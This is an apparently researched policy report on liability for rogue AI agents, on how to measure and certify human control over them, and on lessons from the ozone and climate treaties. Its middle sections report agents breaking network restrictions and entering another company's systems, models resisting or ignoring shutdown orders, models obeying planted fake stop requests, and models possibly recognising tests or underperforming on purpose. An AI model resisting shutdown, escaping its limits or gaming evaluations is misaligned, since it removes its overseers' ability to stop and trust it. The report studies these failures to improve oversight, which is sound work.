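Under the ordinary legal rule of negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The overlooked security practices would help a claimant prove that failure, but the Panel's more serious finding could help the defendant, because if current training methods can produce agents that break their instructions, a developer can argue that reasonable care would not have removed the risk. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework in that situation. Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which American law makes the operator pay for harm even if it was careful. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also supports liability but thinks the law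 needs three changes first.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on English law, considers existing doctrines sufficient and expects judges to extend them by analogy, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. By contrast, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and expressly covers software and AI, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates individuals and not companies. Courts can also hold AI companies liable without new legislation. In June a German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026).

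Liability is weakest when the harm is very small or very large. The data known to have been taken in the summer were mostly benchmark answers, so any damages might be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, even though the same behaviour could be disastrous in a hospital's network. The Panel also notes that some losses would be too large for a single firm to cover. Insurance could fill part of that gap. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes how insurers could charge safer developers lower premiums and how governments could make cover compulsory, as they do for drivers. But to set those premiums, insurers would have to measure how well developers control their agents before any harm occurs, which liability alone doesn't require.

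### What changed after the brief

The Panel released the brief in an unedited version so that world leaders would have it when they gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered it the same day in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). Two days later, Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a human had done them, and that the companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The speech placed no duty on any state or company.

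Other responses were also commentary. On 29 September, Toh (2026) was still setting out how American legislators should investigate the failures, as a step towards regulation, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*. On 3 October, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission published *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), which is about the brief.

No government or company appears to have announced a change and credited the brief with it. Even if one had tightened its rules that autumn, it would be hard to tell how much the brief contributed, because the reports by OpenAI and METR had come out almost four weeks earlier. According to The Decoder, METR had already proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to deeper investigation. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had also already warned about models escaping their test environments.

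The Panel added the judgement of 40 experts from all regions, some of whom had been reluctant to discuss loss of control a few months earlier. That judgement may persuade governments that would not trust an American company or evaluator. But the brief sets no threshold, so a legislature that wanted to act on it would still have to decide how reliable human control must be and how to test for it.

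## Turning human control into something that can be measured

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that human oversight "is not operationalized as a measurable requirement". Operationalising a requirement means specifying what an inspector would observe and count to decide whether a company meets it. The panel cites only a legal commentary on the oversight article of the EU's AI Act for its statement, which is therefore better evidence of how lawmakers have written the duty than of what engineers could measure.

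The Panel also counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and reports that some have no measurement tools, while others measure only inputs. For example, a company can report that it employs 50 reviewers without showing whether they catch mistakes.

### Candidates for a measure

Each of the three kinds of human control needs its own measures:

| Kind of control | Possible measure | What a good score can hide |
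|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Share of consequential actions that a person reviews | Reviewers may approve without reading |
| Approval of each decision | Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | Real faults may be harder to spot |
| Power to intervene | Share of stop orders that the system obeys | The system may behave differently outside the test |
| Power to intervene | Time from a stop order to a full halt | The order may come too late |
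| Goals and limits | Share of runs in which the agent stays within its limits | Nobody may notice some of the breaches |

All of these need careful definitions. "Consequential" could cover a bank refusing a loan or a programming agent deleting data. A planted fault is a mistake that the tester inserts so that the right answer is known. Airports test their security staff this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

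A "full halt" is also hard to define, because an agent can start other programs or hand work to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends that overseers track all such sub-processes so that a stop order reaches them too. Shutdown time should then include the time until the last of them has ended. A second measurement should cover how long people take to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a faster shutdown procedure would not have shortened that delay.

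Stopping an agent is only part of controlling it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Researchers have also begun to test redirection. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes tests built on 165 web tasks, such as online shopping, in which a simulated user adds to, revises or withdraws the request while the agent is working.

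### Whether models accept a stop order

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In 2025 the group gave 13 leading models a series of easy maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs.

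Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the result. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, their team read the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same set-up. Gemini treated the maths as its main goal, and its reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. Once the researchers told the models that shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The team did not rule out a drive for self-preservation but saw no compelling evidence of one in this set-up.

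Some readers disagreed with the reply. One thought the original instructions were clear enough, because a person who had agreed to give up the pen during a quiz would not normally hide it. Another accepted that explicit instructions work in a known case, but doubted that developers could write one for every undesirable action that might be useful to a capable model.

An inspector doesn't need to settle the question of motive, because the change in the rates is a problem under either explanation. The same models passed or failed depending on a few sentences in their instructions, and a company under inspection would naturally choose the sentences that made its model pass. A standard test would have to fix the wording, or try many wordings and report the worst result. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered only one task, with nothing harmful at stake, so it provides little evidence about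 how models would behave in a catastrophe.

A much larger test followed in October 2026. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a stop request into records of agents working on software tasks and recorded how seven models responded. The records covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, two of benchmark problems and one of recorded sessions with real developers. The request was tested in six wordings and at ten positions in each record, which made 3,000 tests per model and collection, or 63,000 in all. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on the two benchmarks and in 1.4% on the developer sessions.

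The researchers also ran 300 tests per model and benchmark without the signature check. In a further experiment they hid stop requests in files that the agent had to read, where an outsider could have put them. The right response there was to carry on working. The results below are all for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
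|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine stop requests but also most of the false ones, so a saboteur could easily switch it off. A stop test therefore has to report both how often a model ignores genuine requests and how often it obeys false ones. The signature check helped most models but did not remove the problem. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In some cases, the models said they had put the unfinished task first.

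The test covers only how a model responds after it receives a request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never giving the order. The researchers also blocked any further commands, so an answer of "terminate" shows only that the model agreed to stop, not that a running process ended.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared asking an agent to stop with forcing it to. In 40 runs of a routine server check, two older OpenAI models never stopped after a halt notice and issued about 2.5 further commands on average. Counting commands after the notice is a useful addition to measuring the delay in seconds, since a fast agent can do a lot of damage in one second. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. Munirathinam then used a program outside the model to end the session as soon as the notice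 appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas the notice alone stopped 23% of runs of the same task.

### How closely people supervise

A stop mechanism also needs somebody to use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, became caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that riders had passed the trapped man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could have used.

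Most of the recent data on people who supervise AI agents comes from programming, where an agent typically asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

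A planted-fault test is more informative. According to the developer site Hyrax, Anthropic showed human testers dangerous commands, and they caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automated approval the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the outcome, and outsiders should repeat the test. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. People may read one substantial document more carefully than a stream of small requests.

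Reviewers also seem to relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, and the typical size of the agents' submissions did not change. Nobody knew how many faults the agents' code contained, so the study cannot rule out that reviewers had learned the code was good.

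In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 130 of 203 often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, so approval requests may get the least attention where people delegate the most. Those who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve risky actions, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands, without close review. These results are self-reported, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit carelessness.

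The number of requests matters as much as the reviewer's diligence. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a person asked to approve five actions a day with one asked to approve 500, and expects the second to be clicking "approve" automatically by the 300th. A rule that required review of every action could therefore make control worse. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A tired reviewer who sees them all and catches 5% of the harmful ones will stop one every two days. If a filter passes on only 100 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, a fresher reviewer who catches half of those will stop four a day. Control improves even though the share of actions reviewed falls from 100% to 10%.

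To counter fatigue, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that companies rotate people between tasks, have them regularly practice the job without AI, and use software to flag low-quality approvals. Planted faults would show whether any of these measures worked.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model obeys every one of *n* stop orders in a test. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because rare failures may not turn up in a limited number of tests. If the tests are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, and treat it as a 95% upper bound:

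(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people then gave a stop order in a million runs a day, the test results would still be consistent with up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests could not show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean tests.

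In the October experiment, four of the seven models had no failures in their 3,000 tests on developer sessions. If those tests were independent, this would suggest an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But the tests reused the same 50 sessions 60 times each. If a model's response depended entirely on the session, the 3,000 tests would be only as informative as 50, and the bound would be about 6%. The real bound is somewhere between 0.1% and 6%.

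The confidence intervals that Biyani and colleagues calculate do not show how high the failure rate could be when a model has no recorded failures. They calculate the intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from their own results, and if those results contain no failures, neither do the samples. For Grok 4.6 in one set of 300 tests, they therefore give an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%, whereas the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1%.

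A test without failures also shows only how a model behaves under the conditions of that test. Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 0.0% with the signature check and 23% without it. A regulator who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk of failure in a workplace without the check.

### When a model recognises the test

The 3/*n* rule treats each test as a random sample of the situations that a model will meet in use. Evaluation awareness breaks this assumption even if the testers make no other mistake. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, so repeating the same test a thousand times would have produced a thousand good results. Perez notes that managers and engineers were behind that scheme, but the Panel warns that an AI model might lower its score on a test of dangerous abilities either on people's instructions or on its own.

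Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always obeys in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Only 30 of 3,000 clean tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 10%. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound, however many more tests of the same kind are run. The testers would not know which case they were in, because the record would look equally clean.

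To gauge how recognisable their tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark tests scored about 0.95 and 0.98 on average. The developer sessions scored 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 after it, so the request itself made them look much more like tests. Real-world transcripts in a separate collection scored 0.81, which suggests that tests built from recorded work can look about as natural as ordinary use. But these are other models' estimates, and the model under test may notice different clues.

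A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. The DeepMind team compared the maths experiment to an escape room, where a player may treat a warning that the game will end as part of the game. Suspecting a test may therefore have made a model resist more often. So testers who know that a model has recognised a test still don't know whether to adjust the result up or down.

The Panel describes two ways to rely less on staged tests. One is to examine the model's internal activity, for example with a program trained to detect dishonesty from it, though outside evaluators would need deeper access than they usually get. The other is to keep measuring after release, with real users and real tasks. Developers have no common standard for doing this while protecting users' privacy, and they may be unable to see how people use models that anyone can download.

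### Can anyone certify human control?

Engineers in other fields have long certified stop mechanisms, which is the best reason to think that the same could work for AI. The industrial standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, bringing the machine to a controlled halt and then cutting the power, and a controlled halt with the power left on. At a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Perez also gives the example of railways, where regulators can't change the distance a train needs to stop at a given speed, but can limit its speed so that the distance is short enough.

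For AI, this approach would put most of the safety mechanisms outside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning, and to offer milder steps, such as slowing or isolating the agent, before full termination. An agent's access rights would serve as the speed limit. Munirathinam's external program shows the advantage. By the 3/*n* rule, its 120 successes alone would allow a failure rate as high as 2.5%, but inspectors can also read a short program and work out what it will do, which nobody can yet do reliably for a large model. Evaluation awareness also matters less, because the stop works whether or not the model complies.

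One argument against certification is that agents can work against being stopped. A train resists a stop only through its momentum, Perez writes, but a capable agent can model the mechanisms meant to halt it and act to defeat them. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on network access that were also outside the model. Once an agent has reached other computers, stopping it at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Perez had two AI models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, mostly the technical means to carry it out were missing.

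A proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a further reason for doubt. It shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its off switch. Thorstad questions how much this shows about real systems. His dog would rather eat whatever it has found in the street but drops it when asked, so an agent can prefer to carry on and still obey. That is a fair objection to treating resistance as inevitable, but a certifier would need positive evidence that a particular model will allow itself to be shut down even if it prefers to stay on.

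Aircraft certification applies to a fixed design, but developers replace AI models every few months and users connect them to new tools. The Panel says evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. A certificate might therefore lapse whenever any of these changed.

The two cases largely concern different claims. An authority could now certify that a particular installation halts within a stated time when its operator cuts it off, provided the agent cannot escape, but not that a frontier model will never try to escape. Certifying the shutdown may be enough for a customer-service agent with few access rights, but it would not cover the main danger from agents with the hacking skills that OpenAI was testing in July.

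### What a scientific body could standardise now

The Panel could use its 2027 annual report to set out common definitions and a common way of reporting results that regulators, standards bodies and companies could adopt. The most useful definition would be of a stop, specifying when timing starts, which sub-processes and delegated tasks are included, and what state the system must be in at the end. Only 7 of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping, and none of them fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption or when operation may resume.

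Stop tests could also have a standard report. It would give the exact wording of the order, the number of tests, the number of genuinely different tasks, both error rates, and the upper bound as well as the observed rate. It would separate stops where the model complied with the order from stops enforced from outside the model. It would also include an estimate of how recognisable the tests were, with a warning that no bound applies to real use if the model could recognise them.

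The natural standard for human reviewers is a test under normal working conditions. Testers would plant known faults at a realistic rate throughout the shift, and the company would publish the percentage caught and the number of decisions each reviewer handled. An average catch rate would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session than at the start.

Governments have to decide separately what failure rate is acceptable for each use. A rate of 0.1% might be tolerable in an agent that sorts email and unacceptable in one that controls a power grid. Governments could already limit how long an enforced stop may take to halt a system, or set a minimum catch rate for reviewers. A maximum rate of disobedience for the model would be much harder to enforce, because a company could meet it with a model that had merely learned to recognise the test and obey during it.

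## Ozone and climate: similar advice, different enforcement

Since the late 1980s, scientists have advised governments on two threats to the atmosphere, and they were right about both. Some manufactured chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and greenhouse gases were warming the planet. Governments responded to the ozone advice with a treaty that ended nearly all production of the worst chemicals. The climate advice led to a series of treaties, and under the latest one each state sets its own target and can miss it without penalty.

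### How the ozone treaty tightens its own limits

The main culprits were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of them each country may produce and consume. Inspectors don't have to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators, because "consumption" means production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 500 tonnes, imports 100 and exports 200 has consumed 400. Some substances do more damage than others, so governments multiply each tonnage by the substance's ozone depleting potential and add up the results for each group of substances:

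calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each substance × its ozone depleting potential)

CFC-11 has an ozone-depleting potential of 1 and CFC-113 has one of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of each count as 180 tonnes in total. Each government can compare its own total with its legal limit.

At least every four years, the parties must reassess the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels have a year to report. The panels study both the state of the ozone layer and what industry could use instead of each chemical. Governments therefore learn at about the same time why a tighter limit is needed and whether it is feasible.

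The parties can then act on the advice without a new treaty. To tighten the limit on a substance that the Protocol already lists, they can adopt an "adjustment". They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates it, and no parliament has to ratify it. By joining the Protocol, a state consents to such future limits, and it can escape one only by leaving.

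The voting rule was part of a bargain. The original text also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the biggest users could block a decision. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that condition with the two separate majorities.

The parties used the clause almost immediately. The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) were in force by March 1991. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the deadline forward to January 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that these adjustments also became binding on all parties, in September 1993. If each change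 had needed ratification, many countries would probably still have been debating the first when the parties adopted the second.

Adjustments cover only substances already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

### Why countries joined and stayed

A treaty that restricted only its members would have given companies a reason to move factories to non-member countries. The Montreal Protocol therefore required parties to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. It also provided for bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it met the Protocol's limits. The bans apply to each substance separately, so a party that refuses to ratify an amendment counts as a non-party for the substances the amendment adds.

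The drafters also considered goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 the parties decided that restricting such goods was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator's cooling system, but can't tell by looking at a circuit board which solvent the factory used to clean it.

Poorer countries had less reason to join, since richer ones had caused most of the damage. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person each year got ten extra years to comply. The London meeting created a Multilateral Fund, in which richer parties pay the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The Protocol acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this help. A developing country that cannot meet its obligations because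 the help was inadequate can notify the other parties, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

Each party reports its production, imports and exports of the chemicals every year and must license its trade in them. The 1987 treaty left the procedure for handling violations to be decided later, and the parties adopted one in 1992. A committee of ten parties examines suspected cases, and the full meeting can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, but it cannot impose fines. These measures are mild by the standards of domestic law, although a suspension that affected trade could be expensive.

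### The factories that nobody had reported

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. The Protocol required production for such uses to end everywhere by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that somebody was probably still making the chemical.

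They used air samples from remote stations of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, so its concentration should have fallen faster as the remaining stock in old foam ran down. Instead it fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, and later by only about 1.0. A slower fall could mean higher emissions or slower destruction. Two further observations pointed to emissions:

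- The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half. Most industry is in the north, so new emissions raise the concentration there first.
- At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia. Researchers had not seen this pattern before 2013.

Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, though changes in air circulation might explain up to half of the apparent rise. They thought old foam was an improbable source, because the rate at which it released the gas would have had to double in 15 years. New, unreported production was the most likely explanation.

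Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then looked for the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution had travelled, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The researchers couldn't locate the rest, partly because few stations measure the air often enough near other possible sources.

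Journalists and campaigners had meanwhile looked for the factories. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* cites reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and says the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. The parties to the Protocol asked their technology experts to investigate. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to their earlier level or slightly below it.

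The scientists' publication may not fully explain this success. Emissions of two related chemicals suggest that production was already declining in 2017–2018, and the first study came out only in May 2018. By then, the illegal production had continued for about five years, and up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 may remain in foam and other products, from which it will leak for decades. The parties do not appear to have formally penalised China, and the visible consequences fell on factories under Chinese law.

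The case is the clearest example of a check that worked without the cooperation of the country concerned. Official reports showed almost no production of CFC-11, but South Korea and Japan could measure the gas in the air on their own territory, and it has no natural source. Inspectors of AI companies have no equivalent, because an AI agent that ignores a stop order in a data centre releases nothing that a neighbouring country can sample.

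Even for ozone, the checks have gaps. Chemical companies can still use controlled substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because the Protocol does not count this use as production. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* indicates that some of this production goes unreported. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another controlled chemical, more than a decade after countries should have ended its ordinary uses. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports rising emissions of a CFC replacement that is itself being phased out. Still, according to *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, the phase-out avoided massive ozone losses, and the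 Antarctic ozone hole shows signs of healing.

### Governments approve the climate science

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, but they do not approve the long underlying chapters this way. Delegates propose changes to the draft summary, and the authors, who attend the session, can reject wording that contradicts the chapters. A sentence is approved only when no government maintains an objection.

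Governments approve the summaries of climate reports line by line, but the experts on the ozone panels write their own summaries without this approval. Ozone science has still had the stronger legal effect, despite its weaker political endorsement. Government approval therefore can't be what makes advice enforceable. No government approves the AI Panel's reports, but that doesn't by itself prevent them from having legal effect.

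The IPCC's first report, in 1990, informed the negotiations on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which states adopted in 1992. The convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but sets no figure for what is dangerous. Industrialised countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, but not a firm duty to do so. They did agree to report their emissions, and IPCC methods allow them to add different gases together as tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This gives climate treaties a usable measure, much like the one for ozone.

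The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for that measure. Industrialised countries had to cut their combined emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012, with a separate target for each country. The enforcement branch of Kyoto's compliance committee had penalties that were stricter on paper than anything in the ozone treaty. A country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. The committee could also suspend a country from trading emission allowances.

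But the penalty mattered only if the country accepted an allowance for the next period, and each country negotiated its own. Kyoto also required an amendment to make such penalties legally binding, but the parties never adopted one. The United States signed the protocol but didn't ratify it. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and its withdrawal took effect in December 2012, before the committee could rule on its final figures.

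The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly all countries, partly because it requires less of them. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each state must submit its own target and update it every five years, but has no legal duty to achieve it. A committee of experts oversees compliance and must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. It can offer help and point out that a state has failed to submit a target. Even if the IPCC showed that all the targets together were far too weak, that alone would not put any state in breach of the agreement.

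### The dispute over the IPCC's next reports

Governments control the IPCC's timetable as well as its summaries. For almost three years, they have failed to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, which cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the sixth failure in a row, at the October meeting in Addis Ababa. One group of countries wants all three reports in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's formal review of collective progress, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and emissions later.

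The case for waiting is partly practical. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so finishing in 2028 would leave less than three years, the shortest schedule yet. Supporters of a slower pace also say the IPCC should not tie its science to a political deadline. But a climate envoy from a Pacific island state, quoted by Carbon Brief, called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying science that islanders need to save lives.

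By October the choice had narrowed to four timetables. In two of them, all three reports would appear by October 2028, and in the other two at least one would slip into 2029. But the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and in all four timetables only the report on climate science would be out by then. On the fastest schedule, the other two reports would still appear before ministers met.

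The dispute then extended to the budget, because some countries objected to proposals that seemed to favour a particular timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC could not have paid for meetings or much of its everyday work. At an online session in early December, governments agreed on a partial budget, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to.

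Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments put off the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a delay have already got one without winning a vote.

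A government can delay an assessment more easily at the IPCC than under the ozone treaty. The treaty requires an assessment at least every four years, so a government that disliked the likely findings would have to persuade the others to break or change the treaty. The IPCC's governments have to agree on a schedule for each round of reports, and any of them can hold up the decision.

### The American withdrawal

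The United States is now leaving the UN climate system altogether. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that the withdrawal covers both the 1992 convention and the IPCC, and that the administration accused many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". The United States objected to the AI Panel in similar terms a few weeks later.

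The withdrawal from the Paris Agreement had begun a year earlier. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the other parties. A second notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date the country will leave the convention. The IPCC is not a treaty, so leaving it involves no such waiting period. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American exit explains that, for UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding.

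The United States is the second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases. It had already left the Paris Agreement once, under Trump's first administration, and rejoined in 2021, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes. In October 2026, UNEP projected about 0.1 °C more warming than a year earlier, even if all countries kept their promises, and attributed the increase to the American withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026). Because the projection assumes that countries keep their promises, it reflects the cuts the United States had pledged, which may differ from the cuts it would actually have made.

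### Where the two systems differ

| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Expert panels, which the parties must convene for a review at least every four years | IPCC reports, with summaries that governments approve and a timetable that they negotiate |
| Measure | Tonnes weighted by damage to ozone | Tonnes weighted by warming effect |
| Rule | Binding limits that the parties can tighten without ratification | Targets that each state sets and has no legal duty to achieve |
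| Check | National reports, and air monitoring that can expose false ones | National reports and expert review, with less help from air monitoring |
| Consequence | Help, cautions or loss of treaty rights; trade bans for non-parties | Help and publicity |

Both systems have the first two steps in place. Checking is harder for climate, because forests, soils and oceans also release and absorb carbon dioxide, so a reading at a remote station is weaker evidence of what a particular country's factories emit. But the systems differ most in their rules and in the consequences for breaking them.

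Many people attribute this gap to differences between the industries involved. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. CFCs were a small part of their business, and they could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels provide energy for most of the world economy, and some states depend on them for most of their income. On this view, almost any treaty would have worked for ozone and none would have worked for climate.

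The ozone treaty's exceptions support part of this explanation. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers use to treat soil and traders use to fumigate cargo. The parties set a date for ending its production but allowed continued use where they agreed it was critical, and they exempted quarantine treatments from the limits. The treaty was more lenient where users had no good alternative, even though it had the same panels and trade bans.

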